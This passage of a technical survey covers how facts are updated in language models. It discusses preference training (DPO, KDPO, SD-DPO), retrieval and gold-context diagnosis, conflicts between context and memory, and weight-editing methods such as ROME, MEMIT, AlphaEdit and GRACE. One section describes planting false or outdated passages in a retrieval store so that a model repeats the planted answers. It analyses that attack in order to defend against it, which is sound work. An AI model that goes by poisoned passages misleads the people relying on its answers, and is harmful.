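With β = 0.1, the loss has fallen from −log σ(0) = 0.693 at the start to −log σ(1.1) = 0.287, and the new answer is now about 55 times as likely as the old one. But the new answer's probability is still only 0.0003, so the model will almost never give it. Nearly all the probability has gone to other answers, which do not appear in the loss. The model could instead give an answer like the "South America" that Fu and colleagues saw.

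This is an extreme case. DPO's gradient also pushes the chosen answer up, at first as strongly as it pushes the rejected answer down. But both pushes act on the same weights, so they can partly cancel, and the loss falls whether the chosen answer becomes more likely or the rejected one becomes less likely.

A likelihood term changes this. With CPO at β = 0.1 and α = 1, the preference part of the loss falls from 1.10 to 0.51 in the same example, but the likelihood part stays at 8. The total is still 8.51, and it can fall much further only if the new answer becomes more probable. The likelihood term also falls much faster than the DPO loss as ℓ⁺ increases, at a constant rate of 1 compared with 0.05 at the start of the example and 0.025 at the end.

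The original SimPO has the same weakness as DPO, but the version in MS-Swift, the ModelScope library that Fu and colleagues used to train their models, may not. According to ModelScope's *RLHF*, a guide to the library's preference methods, this version adds a likelihood term with a default weight of 1.0, and users must set the weight to 0 to get the original algorithm. ModelScope's earlier documentation gives the same default. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a similar library, treats the combination as a separate method called "CPO-SimPO".

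The added term makes a large difference in the example. If both answers are one token long, the original SimPO loss at the guide's default settings (β = 2, γ = 1) falls from 15 to 0.001, and training nearly stops while the new answer still has a probability of only 0.0003. With the added term, a loss of about 8 remains. Fu and colleagues give their learning rates and batch size but no value for this weight, so their SimPO runs probably included the term. Their CPO and SimPO scores are consistent with this, as they differ by less than a point. If so, their comparison tests three forms of fine-tuning with a preference term and provides little evidence about preference learning alone.

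For DPO, ModelScope recommends fine-tuning on the chosen answers first, and offers an optional setting that mixes the ordinary fine-tuning loss into DPO.

### Editing facts with DPO

An early attempt to use DPO for facts came from Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization*. They call their method KDPO. It handles one fact at a time and trains a single layer:

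1. It copies the current model to serve as the reference.
2. It asks the model for its current answer and uses that as the rejected answer.
3. It trains for eight steps, then asks again.
4. It stops when the model gives the new answer, or after ten rounds.

On average a fact took four rounds and 29 steps.

KDPO differs from ordinary DPO mainly in how it obtains the rejected answer. Suppose the model should now say that Lionel Messi was born in "Milan, Italy" instead of "Rosario, Argentina". Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of "Argentina" after "Rosario", which may damage the model's correct knowledge of where Rosario is. KDPO uses teacher forcing, so the model predicts the country after reading "Milan". If it predicts "Italy", the chosen and rejected answers agree at that position, their terms in the loss cancel, and training doesn't change the link between city and country.

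Rozner and colleagues tested KDPO on four sets of facts, with 100 or 500 updates in sequence. After 500 updates to Llama 3 8B, KDPO averaged 87.4% success and 35.2% locality, compared with 81.8% and 11.4% for FT-M, the fine-tuning method discussed earlier. On Llama 2, FT-M had slightly higher success (93.5% against 92.2%) but lower locality (27.3% against 45.4%). These runs trained FT-M on one fact after another, which Yang and colleagues later found badly harms its performance, so the results do not show that KDPO beats fine-tuning done well.

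KDPO's advantage over ordinary DPO is less certain. The two were about equal after 100 updates. After 500 invented updates to Qwen1.5-7B, KDPO had 84.5% success and 43.6% locality, and DPO had 77.1% and 20.8%. But for Llama 2 on ZsRE, the paper gives KDPO's locality as 38.9% in one table and 50.5% in another. DPO's locality was 41.8%, so KDPO is ahead on this measure only if the higher figure is right. That figure is probably a copying error, because all four scores beside it match those for a different dataset.

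Some of the printed outputs resemble the failure in the worked example. When asked which network first aired *The Smothers Brothers Comedy Hour*, the model output "BC" before the update and "NationalBC" after ordinary DPO. The target was "NBC". The odd spelling suggests that Rozner and colleagues supplied the correct earlier tokens when they produced these outputs. If so, DPO replaced the model's old first token with another wrong one. This seems to have happened in four of their eight examples, but they chose the examples to illustrate their own method, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often it happens.

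### DPO and GRPO against LoRA

*MedKIT* tests more directly whether preference training installs facts better than ordinary training. Each of its facts states whether one cancer treatment is superior to, inferior to, or no different from another. In each DPO pair, the chosen answer is the correct label and the rejected answer is sampled from the other labels. The researchers made pairs from both the original question and a version with the two treatments swapped.

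*MedKIT* also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that needs no rejected answers. The model writes several answers to a question, and a rule gives each one a reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. An answer earned a reward for matching the correct label and a smaller one for being a valid label at all. If these rewards were 1 and 0.2 (invented values), a group with one correct label, two wrong but valid labels and one invalid reply would receive 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, with an average of 0.4. Training would therefore favour the correct answer by 0.8 and discourage the others by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

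GRPO can reinforce a correct answer only if the model generates it. With three labels this happens often, since the untrained models were right about a third of the time. It would be rare for the fact in the worked example. At a probability of 0.0003, about one in 370 groups of eight answers would contain the right one.

Both methods trained LoRA matrices on successive batches of facts, as did the comparison method, LoRA-Merge, which uses ordinary fine-tuning. All three produced large gains on the original question that shrank as the tests moved further from it. DPO and GRPO consistently gained less than LoRA-Merge, but *MedKIT* reports this only as a chart, so the exact size of the difference is unknown. One would expect DPO to do worse because its loss has no likelihood term. When training lowers the probability of "superior", some of that probability can move to "no difference" even if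 the right answer is "inferior".

### Preference training after the fact is learned

Two methods from September 2026 teach the facts through ordinary training and use preference pairs for another purpose. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) first trains a model on many paraphrases of each fact, then uses preference pairs to help it give the stored fact when asked. The chosen answer is the correct one, and the rejected answer is sampled from the model after the first stage.

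By then the model often answers correctly. On AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time, 85% of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the chosen ones only in style, such as length and wording. Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of these correct answers. The proposed fix, SD-DPO, uses a second language model to find such pairs and trains on them with the correct sampled answer as the preferred one.

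The reversed pairs get a smaller weight so that training does not teach the opposite style. Out of 1,000 pairs, 148 have a wrong rejected answer and push the model towards the style of the chosen answers. The other 852 are reversed and push it away from that style. If the difference in style is about the same in every pair, giving each reversed pair a weight of 148/852, or about 0.17, cancels the style effects at the start of training and leaves the difference in facts.

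Yamamoto and Kawahara tested this on 8,819 changed facts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The model had to give the new fact or the old one, depending on the time period in the question.

| Training | New fact | Old fact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases only | 89.2% | 87.8% | 88.5% |
| Paraphrases, then DPO | 62.0% | 85.5% | 73.8% |
| Paraphrases, then SD-DPO | 98.7% | 97.6% | 98.2% |

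Ordinary DPO thus made the model worse at the facts it had just learned. The same contrast appeared with two other models. The results come from one run per model, and gpt-5-mini both judged the training pairs and scored the answers. But the differences are too large for either limitation to matter much.

The gain was smaller on questions about long stories. SD-DPO raised accuracy from 56.2% to 59.2% at its best checkpoint, while ordinary DPO stayed within noise of the starting point or fell below it. Discarding the pairs whose rejected answer was correct did not help either. Too much preference training lowered accuracy with both losses. At the higher learning rate, final accuracy with each loss was about six points below its best checkpoint.

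*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* introduces GLIME, which teaches each fact with the ordinary likelihood loss. At the same time, it trains on preferred and dispreferred replies to general chat prompts unrelated to the injected facts, using a DPO-like loss without a reference model. This preference training is meant to keep the model's general behaviour stable as facts accumulate. GLIME also retrains on a few earlier facts at each step and blocks weight changes in directions that earlier updates used.

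Removing the preference pairs barely changed a Llama 3.1 model's recall of the injected facts (83.0% to 82.6%), but accuracy on reworded questions fell from 80.0% to 74.5%, locality from 37.9% to 18.7%, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the facts from 63.3% to 1.4%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form rather than lost the facts. The preference pairs therefore seem to protect the model's ability to follow instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies might do the same, but the experiment did not test this.

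## Retrieval and the gold-context test

With retrieval, a correct answer depends on whether the search finds the right passage and whether the model uses it. To find out which step failed, researchers use the gold-context test, which skips the search and gives the model a passage that contains the answer.

### From documents to an answer

A retrieval system starts with a store of documents, such as news articles or research abstracts. Software cuts them into passages, because a whole document may not fit in the prompt and usually covers several subjects. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, cut Wikipedia articles about events of 2024 into passages of 1,000 tokens, each sharing 300 tokens with the next. Because of the overlap, a sentence broken by one cut usually appears whole in the neighbouring passage.

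The system then builds an index of the passages. Keyword search indexes their words. Its standard method, BM25, scores a passage D for a question Q by

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(w) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b|D|/L)), summed over the words w in Q

Here f is the number of times w occurs in the passage, |D| is the passage's length and L is the average passage length. The constants k and b are often about 1.2 and 0.75. IDF(w) gives rare words more weight. A common formula for it is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages in the store and n is the number that contain w.

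Suppose a store has 10,000 passages, of which 50 contain "warbler" and 9,900 contain "the". Their IDF values are 5.29 and 0.01, so "the" hardly affects the ranking. In a passage of average length, three occurrences of "warbler" count 1.57 times as much as one, and more occurrences can never raise this above 2.2 times. BM25 works well when the question and the passage share distinctive names. But if the question asks about the bird's "habitat", the word "breeds" in a passage adds nothing to that passage's score.

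*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of vector search in which an embedding model turns each passage and the question q into vectors that reflect their meaning. The system picks the K passages b₁, …, b_K whose vectors have the largest dot products with the question's vector. It places them before the question, so the language model M's answer is M(b₁ ‖ … ‖ b_K ‖ q), where ‖ joins two texts.

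Updated facts are difficult for vector search. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy amended from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the policy, so the system may return either. Storing dates or version numbers with the passages helps. VersionRAG, which tracks document versions, correctly answered 90% of a set of questions about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

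The search query is often just the question, though a question about a picture also needs a query derived from the image. Many systems then rerank the results with a slower but more accurate model. Yang, Song and colleagues took the top 20 passages from a vector search and scored each with a cross-encoder, a model that processes the question and the passage together. They put the best four in the prompt, up to 4,000 tokens, along with three worked examples and an instruction to answer only from the passages.

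### Gold context as an upper limit

A gold-context score estimates how well a model would do if the search always found the right passage. The method can't be deployed, because someone must already know which document answers each question, but it is useful for diagnosing errors. If a model gets 40% of questions right with retrieval and 70% with gold context, up to 30 points may be lost to search failures. The model gets the remaining 30% of questions wrong even when given the right passage.

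The subtraction is only approximate, because a search returns irrelevant passages that can mislead the model even when it also returns the right one. A gold-context score is also a limit only for the model and prompt tested, and a better model may make better use of the same passage.

### MedKIT's diagnosis

*MedKIT* is the fullest attempt to find where retrieval fails. Its document store began with the titles and abstracts of cancer trials published before 2025 and grew as new results arrived. For each question the system retrieved three abstracts, using either BM25 or vector search with a biomedical embedding model.

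The table shows how often the right evidence was among the three and how many points higher the answers scored than those of the same model without retrieval. The gains are averages over five models with 4 or 8 billion parameters.

| Question | BM25 finds evidence | Vector search finds evidence | Gain with BM25 | Gain with gold (GT) | Gain with gold (Abs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 40% | 27% | +11 | +60 | +28 |
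| Reworded | 49% | 33% | −1 | +53 | +19 |
| Treatments swapped | 40% | 29% | 0 | +16 | +23 |
| Open comparison | 32% | 35% | +1 | +20 | +19 |
| Open treatment recommendation | 0% | 3% | 0 | +34 | +40 |

BM25 search fails almost completely on questions about treatment recommendations because they mention only the disease and the clinical setting. The other questions name both treatments, which gives BM25 distinctive words to match.

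*MedKIT* calls its two gold-context variants "oracles" and labels them GT and Abs. GT most likely stands for ground truth, meaning the correct comparison stated outright, and Abs for the trial's abstract. The scores fit this reading. A model given "A is inferior to B" can copy the answer when asked about A and B, but must reverse it when asked about B and A. When the treatments are swapped, the GT gain falls from 60 points to 16, and one medical model did 5 points worse than with no evidence. The Abs gain is smaller on the direct question but barely changes after the swap, as expected if the model has to work out the answer from the abstract each time.

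*MedKIT* concludes that search is the main bottleneck. When the researchers started with an empty store, which left far fewer competing abstracts, the search succeeded much more often. They also gave the gold evidence to a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, to measure how much of the remaining failure came from the small models' reading. On the questions with fixed answers, the difference between Opus and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was smaller than the loss from failed searches.

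The results support this conclusion for the direct question. If the gold abstract adds 28 points and BM25 finds it 40% of the time, retrieval should add about 11 points, which is what *MedKIT* measured. The same calculation predicts a gain of about 9 points for both reworded and swapped questions, but the measured gain was zero or slightly negative. *MedKIT* attributes this to the search's sensitivity to wording, but BM25 found the right evidence more often for reworded questions than for direct ones. The two irrelevant abstracts beside the right one could have misled the models, though they were also present for the direct question. Something other than missing evidence must have caused the shortfall, and it is unclear what.

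*MedKIT* describes the gains on open questions as weak, but treatment recommendations gained 34 to 40 points of a possible 53, which is large. The judge's scores for them had averaged 47 out of 100 beforehand. Some of that gain probably comes from the gold passage naming treatments that the question does not mention. A real search could not identify which of many trials for the same disease the tester had in mind, so no search could match the gold-context result here.

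### Agentic retrieval

In agentic retrieval, the model directs the search itself. *MedKIT*'s version writes a query, looks at the results, may refine the query and search again, and then answers. It found relevant evidence more often than a single search did, but the answers were hardly better. The researchers inspected individual failures and found three recurring kinds:

- The search returned a related but wrong trial, which shared a drug or disease name with the question but not the setting or the outcome measured.
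- The search found the right trial, but the model did not translate its result into the comparison asked for, such as whether treatment 1 is superior to treatment 2.
- The search matched the disease area but missed a critical detail, such as whether the cancer had spread or which regimen served as the comparator.

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models much larger than the small ones above on 144 questions about changing facts. Web search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0% to 64.6%. To diagnose the remaining errors, they checked whether the search results contained the necessary evidence, then reran the model with only the gold evidence. If it answered correctly, they ran it again with the gold evidence and the other search results. If it then failed,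 the other results had misled it.

Both models had more trouble using evidence than finding it, mostly because of misleading search results. *MedKIT* concluded the opposite, but in a very different setting. Its systems picked three abstracts from a store full of near-identical trials, while the larger models could search the web repeatedly. As search improves, a larger share of the remaining errors will come from how models use what they find.

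Hu and colleagues then held the documents fixed and varied only the kind of misleading material. GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% with gold evidence alone. Adding outdated pages lowered this to 64.6%, and adding a mixture of outdated and off-topic pages lowered it to 55.6%. When republished old news and invented claims were added as well, accuracy was 43.1% with the web addresses shown, some of them obviously suspicious, and 34.0% with them hidden. Swapping the source names between true and false documents lowered accuracy by 23.6 points, so the model relied heavily on where a claim came from.

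Asking GPT-5.4-mini to filter the documents before answering raised its accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%. The same step lowered the accuracy of GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller model, from 34.8% to 19.8%. Both changes are about 15 points, much larger than the differences of a few points that would mean little on a test of 144 questions.

### When the passage contradicts memory

A model retains what it learned in training when it reads a passage in the prompt, and both affect the score of each possible next token. Some attention heads, which are parts of the attention layers, mainly promote answers from the prompt, while others mainly promote remembered ones. Suppose a passage correctly says that the ash warbler lives in Germany, but the model remembers Canada. If the two answers start with equal scores, and the passage adds 4 to "Germany" while memory adds 5 to "Canada", then "Canada" ends up about 2.7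 times as likely, so the model favours the old answer even though the correct one is in the prompt.

Real models are less tidy than this example. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites work in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly, so turning off the "memory heads" is not a reliable fix.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measured how often current models keep their own answer when the prompt contradicts their memory, as an updated fact does. Each of 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, followed a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the sentence's answer 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 98.4%. Llama 4 Maverick did so less often, for only 72% of the best-known subjects.

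The models were less likely to change an answer they had already stated. When the false sentence came after the model's own answer in a conversation, GPT-5.5 switched for 94.6% of obscure subjects and 71.0% of well-known ones. Claude's rates were almost the same. Instructions had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

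Models resist the supplied text more in other tests. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models longer passages and asked them for an explanation followed by a choice among four answers. Although told to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim than when it agreed with the model's memory. This was the largest gap among the six models, and the other five had at most 14 billion parameters. Some of these passages were absurd, but plausible contradictions also lowered every model's accuracy. Repeating the passage helped about as much as adding an explanation of the conflict. Contradictions made little difference when models only had to copy out the relevant sentence.

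*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) asked models to report what a document claimed. When the claims contradicted Claude Sonnet's own view, it reported them as written only 66.7% of the time, and 10.3% of the time with step-by-step reasoning. The failures with reasoning often occurred because the model treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment. More reasoning can therefore make a model less likely to accept a surprising update.

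### Trusting the right passage

A model that always followed its prompt would also repeat every false or outdated passage that the search returned. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested this with true and false passages for 3,629 questions about news events. The standard prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if they conflicted. On events before its training ended, GPT-5.1 answered 92.3% of questions correctly when given a true passage, and repeated the false answer 42.7% of the time when given a false one. On events after its training, where it usually had no answer of its own, it repeated the false answer 92.0% of the time when given a false passage.

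GPT-5.1 did worse on the earlier events when the prompt told it to check whether the passage was trustworthy but still treat it as the main source. It repeated 74.8% of the planted answers, and its accuracy with true passages fell to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer. A different prompt said that passages might be misleading and told the model to give its own knowledge priority. With that prompt, the model recovered nearly all the correct answers it had lost under the checking prompt, and its accuracy with true passages stayed within a point of its original level.

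This remedy suits cases where the model's memory is correct. When a fact has been updated, the memory is wrong and the passage is right, so a model following the same instruction would keep the old answer. The true passages about earlier events did not test this case, because they mostly matched what the model had already learned.

Outdated passages can turn a model's correct answers into wrong ones. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform rules. An old document had this effect on 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. Telling the models to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the damage by 5 to 10 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate.

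Clear dates can be enough for a model to pick the right fact when the choice is simple. In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) gave a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model four dated records and asked it what was true before and after a change. It answered all 62 pairs of questions correctly.

More capable models handle some of these problems better but do not avoid them. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), accuracy on conflicts that require several steps of inference rose from 24.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 44.3% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best of seven models. Larger models may even be less resistant to misleading prompts, a trend that *When Context Misleads* (2026) found among Qwen3 models without instruction training. Of the leading models tested in that paper, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but it chose reality over the misleading prompt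 in only 55% of the cases where it chose either. The figure for Gemini 3.5 Flash was 14%.

Large models now accept a short, plain statement of a new fact almost every time, so sticking to what they learned in training is a smaller problem than it was. They still have difficulty deciding when a passage should override memory, and the prompt's instructions often affect that decision as much as the choice of model does.

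### Citing, deleting and restricting facts

A document store keeps each passage as a separate item, so the system can store a title, date and link with each one and show them beside the answer for readers to check. A fine-tuned model has no record of which training example produced an answer. However, the link does not prove that the answer came from the passage. The model may have answered from memory, as the conflict experiments show, so someone still has to compare the answer with the passage.

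Deletion is also simple, because once a developer removes a passage and its index entry, later searches cannot return it. The developer must also find any copies in other documents, and the model may still produce the fact from its original training. Removing a fine-tuned fact is harder because many facts share the same weights. Developers usually retrain the model without the fact or train the model further to suppress the answer. Keeping facts in separate added modules makes them easier to remove, and Siavoshian and colleagues found that removable memory units can support deleting individual facts.

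With retrieval, a company can limit search to documents that the person asking has permission to read. The model never receives the others, so it cannot reveal them. A fact in the weights is available to everyone who uses that model, unless the company maintains separate models or adapters for different groups. Instructing the model to keep the fact secret is weaker protection, because the fact is still in the weights.

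The same flexibility creates a risk, because anyone who can add documents to the store can change the model's answers without touching its weights. GPT-5.1 repeated planted answers about recent events 92% of the time, which suggests how easily this could work. A company therefore has to control who can write to the store as carefully as who can read from it.

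## Knowledge editing in the weights and in side memories

Weight editing computes the change to the weights from an equation, whereas fine-tuning adjusts them in many small steps. Like most memory editing, weight editing works on feed-forward layers, which supposedly act as a lookup table that maps keys to values.

### The feed-forward layer as a key-value store

A feed-forward layer processes one token position at a time with two weight matrices. The first matrix and a non-linear function turn the vector at that position into a longer vector, the key k. The second matrix, W, turns the key into the value v = Wk, which the model adds to the vector at that position. If k represents the ash warbler, v can carry information about the bird, such as where it lives. Attention layers later copy that information to the position where the model produces its answer. To update the stored habitat, an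 editing method changes W so that the same key yields a different value.

W is a single linear map and, unlike a real table, has no separate entry for each fact. Because W is linear, the value of a sum of two keys is always the sum of their values, and changing W for one key usually alters the output for others.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, chose which layer to edit by causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model:

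1. The model completes a factual prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the software records its internal vectors.
2. The model processes the same prompt with random noise in the subject's name, which makes the right answer less likely.
3. The noisy run is repeated, except that one vector gets back its value from the first run. The more the right answer recovers, the more that vector matters for recall.

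Averaged over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the vector at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same position, restoring a feed-forward layer's output recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring an attention layer's output recovered only 1.6. ROME (rank-one model editing), the editing method that came out of this work, therefore changes one feed-forward layer in the middle of the network.

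Causal tracing shows that a layer takes part in recalling a fact, but editing another layer may work just as well. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports differences between where tracing locates facts and where editing succeeds. The fine-tuning experiments behind LocFT-BF also support this, since almost any single layer could hold the new facts.

### Choosing the key and the target value

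ROME obtains the key by running the model on the subject's name, preceded by various short random texts, and averaging the resulting vectors. Averaging makes the key depend less on the words before the name.

ROME finds the target value by replacing the layer's output at the last token of the name with a trial vector, then adjusting that vector by gradient descent until the model answers "Germany". The weights stay fixed during this step. A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuation of "ash warbler is a" close to the original, so that the model still treats the ash warbler as a bird.

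ROME then changes W so that the key gives exactly the target value, while changing the values for a large sample of other keys as little as possible. Its formula handles one fact. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME's successor, MEMIT, differs mainly in minimising the squared error instead of requiring an exact match, which yields a formula for many facts at once.

MEMIT also spreads each fact over several layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) used layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. The method optimises a target vector for layer 8 and calculates the difference between it and the current vector. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recomputes the vectors after each step because a change to one layer affects all the later ones.

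### Deriving MEMIT's update

Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys and the columns of V₁ their target values. K₀ and V₀ contain the keys and values to preserve. MEMIT looks for the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the error on the new facts and the second is the damage to the old ones.

The original weights already give the preserved values, so WK₀ = V₀ and the second term reduces to ‖ΔK₀‖². With R = V₁ − WK₁ for the gap between the target values and the current outputs, the first term becomes ‖ΔK₁ − R‖². At the minimum, the derivative with respect to Δ is zero:

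(ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ + ΔK₀K₀ᵀ = 0.

Collecting the terms in Δ gives

Δ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = RK₁ᵀ,

and therefore, if the matrix in brackets has an inverse,

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The factor RK₁ᵀ ties each new key to the value it lacks. The inverse shrinks the update in directions that many existing keys use.

To represent the facts a model already knows, the formula needs only the matrix K₀K₀ᵀ. Researchers estimate it from a sample, typically 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, because nobody has a list of everything a model knows. They multiply the matrix by a weight that sets how strongly the update protects old facts relative to learning new ones.

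### A worked case with two inputs

Take a layer with two inputs and one output, whose weights are W = (0, 0). The preserved key is (1, 0), with value 0, and the new key is (1, 1), with target 1. The gap R is then 1, and the matrix in brackets is

K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ = [1 0; 0 0] + [1 1; 1 1] = [2 1; 1 1],

with semicolons separating the rows. Its inverse is [1 −1; −1 2], so

Δ = 1 × (1, 1) × [1 −1; −1 2] = (0, 1).

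| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), preserved | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), new | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1), not listed | 0 | 1 |

The update satisfies both conditions exactly but also changes the output for (0, 1), which appears in neither list. If (1, 1) stands for the ash warbler and (0, 1) for another bird, the model may now place that bird in Germany as well. The formula cannot account for this spillover because it measures damage only on the keys supplied to it.

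Adding (0, 1) to the preserved keys does not solve the problem. Since (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), its output must be the sum of theirs, so it cannot be 1 while theirs are both 0. The least-squares compromise is Δ = (1/3, 1/3), which produces an output of 2/3 instead of 1 for the new key and 1/3 instead of 0 for each preserved key. Weighting the preserved keys eight times as heavily reduces their outputs to 0.1 each, but it also reduces the new key's output to 0.2.

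Repairing the spillover later can undo the first injection. Suppose a second injection corrects the output for (0, 1) to 0 while preserving only the output for (1, 0). The formula gives Δ = (0, −1), which returns the weights to (0, 0), so the output for the key from the first injection falls back to 0.

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so adding a single fact usually has little effect on other outputs. But each update slightly shifts the outputs for many unlisted keys, and these shifts accumulate over thousands of updates. Changes in earlier layers also alter the keys that reach later ones, so an estimate of K₀K₀ᵀ from the original model gradually becomes less accurate for the edited model.

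*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports this build-up in GPT-J as 2,000 CounterFact facts were injected one at a time. With MEMIT, the score on neighbouring facts fell continuously, although GPT-J forgot almost three times as many of the earlier injected facts with ROME as with MEMIT.

### AlphaEdit's projection

MEMIT weighs damage against learning. The method that Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, propose instead allows only changes that have no effect on the preserved keys. It computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ and keeps those whose eigenvalue is zero, which are the directions that no preserved key uses. With these as the columns of Û, the projection matrix is P = ÛÛᵀ. Since PK₀ = 0, any update of the form ΔP leaves the preserved outputs unchanged. AlphaEdit then minimises

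‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²,

where K_p contains the keys of previously injected facts. The second term keeps the update small and the third protects the earlier injections. The solution is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

In the worked case, P removes the first coordinate and keeps the second. The formula gives an update of (0, 1/2) because the penalty on update size shrinks it, and a weaker penalty would bring it closer to MEMIT's (0, 1). With either penalty, the output changes for the key (0, 1), which is not on the preserved list. If that key were on the list, the preserved keys would span the whole space, P would be zero, and AlphaEdit could not add anything.

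Large models have a milder version of this problem. Their eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so AlphaEdit treats those up to 0.01 as zero, which makes the guarantee only approximate. The guarantee also covers only the sampled keys. After 2,000 CounterFact updates to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable than the old one for 98.9% of the facts, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But its score on neighbouring facts, which should have stayed the same, fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT.

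Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same success rates as the original study at 2,000 updates. At 5,000 updates, success on all four models was 48–49%, which is about chance because the test only compares the probabilities of two answers. At 10,000, GPT-2 XL and a small Llama model stayed near that level, while Llama 3 8B rose to 69% and GPT-J to 97.8%.

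Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real, but it looks doubtful. If the second test covered all 10,000 facts, as the reported standard errors imply, GPT-J got at least 4,783 of the first 5,000 right. It got only about 2,400 right on the earlier test, so injecting other facts would have had to restore more than 2,300 forgotten ones. A fault in one of GPT-J's two measurements seems more likely, though two other models still showed the collapse at 10,000 facts.

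AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5-3B and two small Llama 3.2 models but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan attribute the Gemma-2 failure to an extra normalisation step after the feed-forward layer. This step rescales the layer's output, so a change to the weights no longer adds to the model's running vector in the simple way AlphaEdit assumes. The Phi-3 result is less informative because the test probably wasn't measuring that model's knowledge properly. Even before editing, Phi-3 assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one for 46% of the facts, compared with 8–22% for the other models.

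### GRACE and the radius dilemma

Memory editing avoids changing W altogether. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attach a list of entries to one layer of a frozen model. Each entry has three parts:

- a key, which is the vector that reaches the layer at the last token of the prompt
- a radius around that key
- a replacement value, which gradient descent adjusts until the model gives the new answer

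For each question, GRACE finds the stored key nearest to the question's vector. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the key's stored value. Otherwise the layer's output stays the same.

GRACE gives a new fact its own entry if the fact's vector is far from all the stored keys. If the vector is near a key with the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius to include it. If the answers differ, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys, so their regions do not overlap. Because each entry is separate, a developer can inspect or delete it without changing the model.

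The initial radius is hard to choose. Suppose a paraphrase of the ash warbler question lies at distance 2 from the stored key, and a question about a different warbler lies at distance 1.5. A radius of 1 misses the paraphrase. A radius of 2.5 includes it but also changes the answer about the other warbler to Germany, and no radius includes the paraphrase without the other question. The choice is easy only if the model places every paraphrase closer to the key than every unrelated question.

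Hartvigsen and colleagues found this trade-off in a small T5 model. With an initial radius of 3.0, GRACE answered unseen rewordings better than with 0.1, but the model performed worse on its original task. The result also depended on which layer they edited, since some layers place similar questions closer together than others.

In a later test, GRACE's edits applied too narrowly. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that after 1,000 ZsRE facts, GRACE scored 0.93 on the injected questions and 1.00 for locality, but only 0.08 on paraphrases. GRACE had handled rewordings better in the T5 experiment, partly because it received some rewordings of each question as injections before being tested on others, and each injection could add a key or widen a radius.

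### WISE and MEMOIR

WISE replaces the list with a second copy of the matrix W, called the side memory, and trains only that copy on the new facts. A question goes through either the original matrix or the side memory. To choose, WISE measures how much the two matrices' outputs differ for that question:

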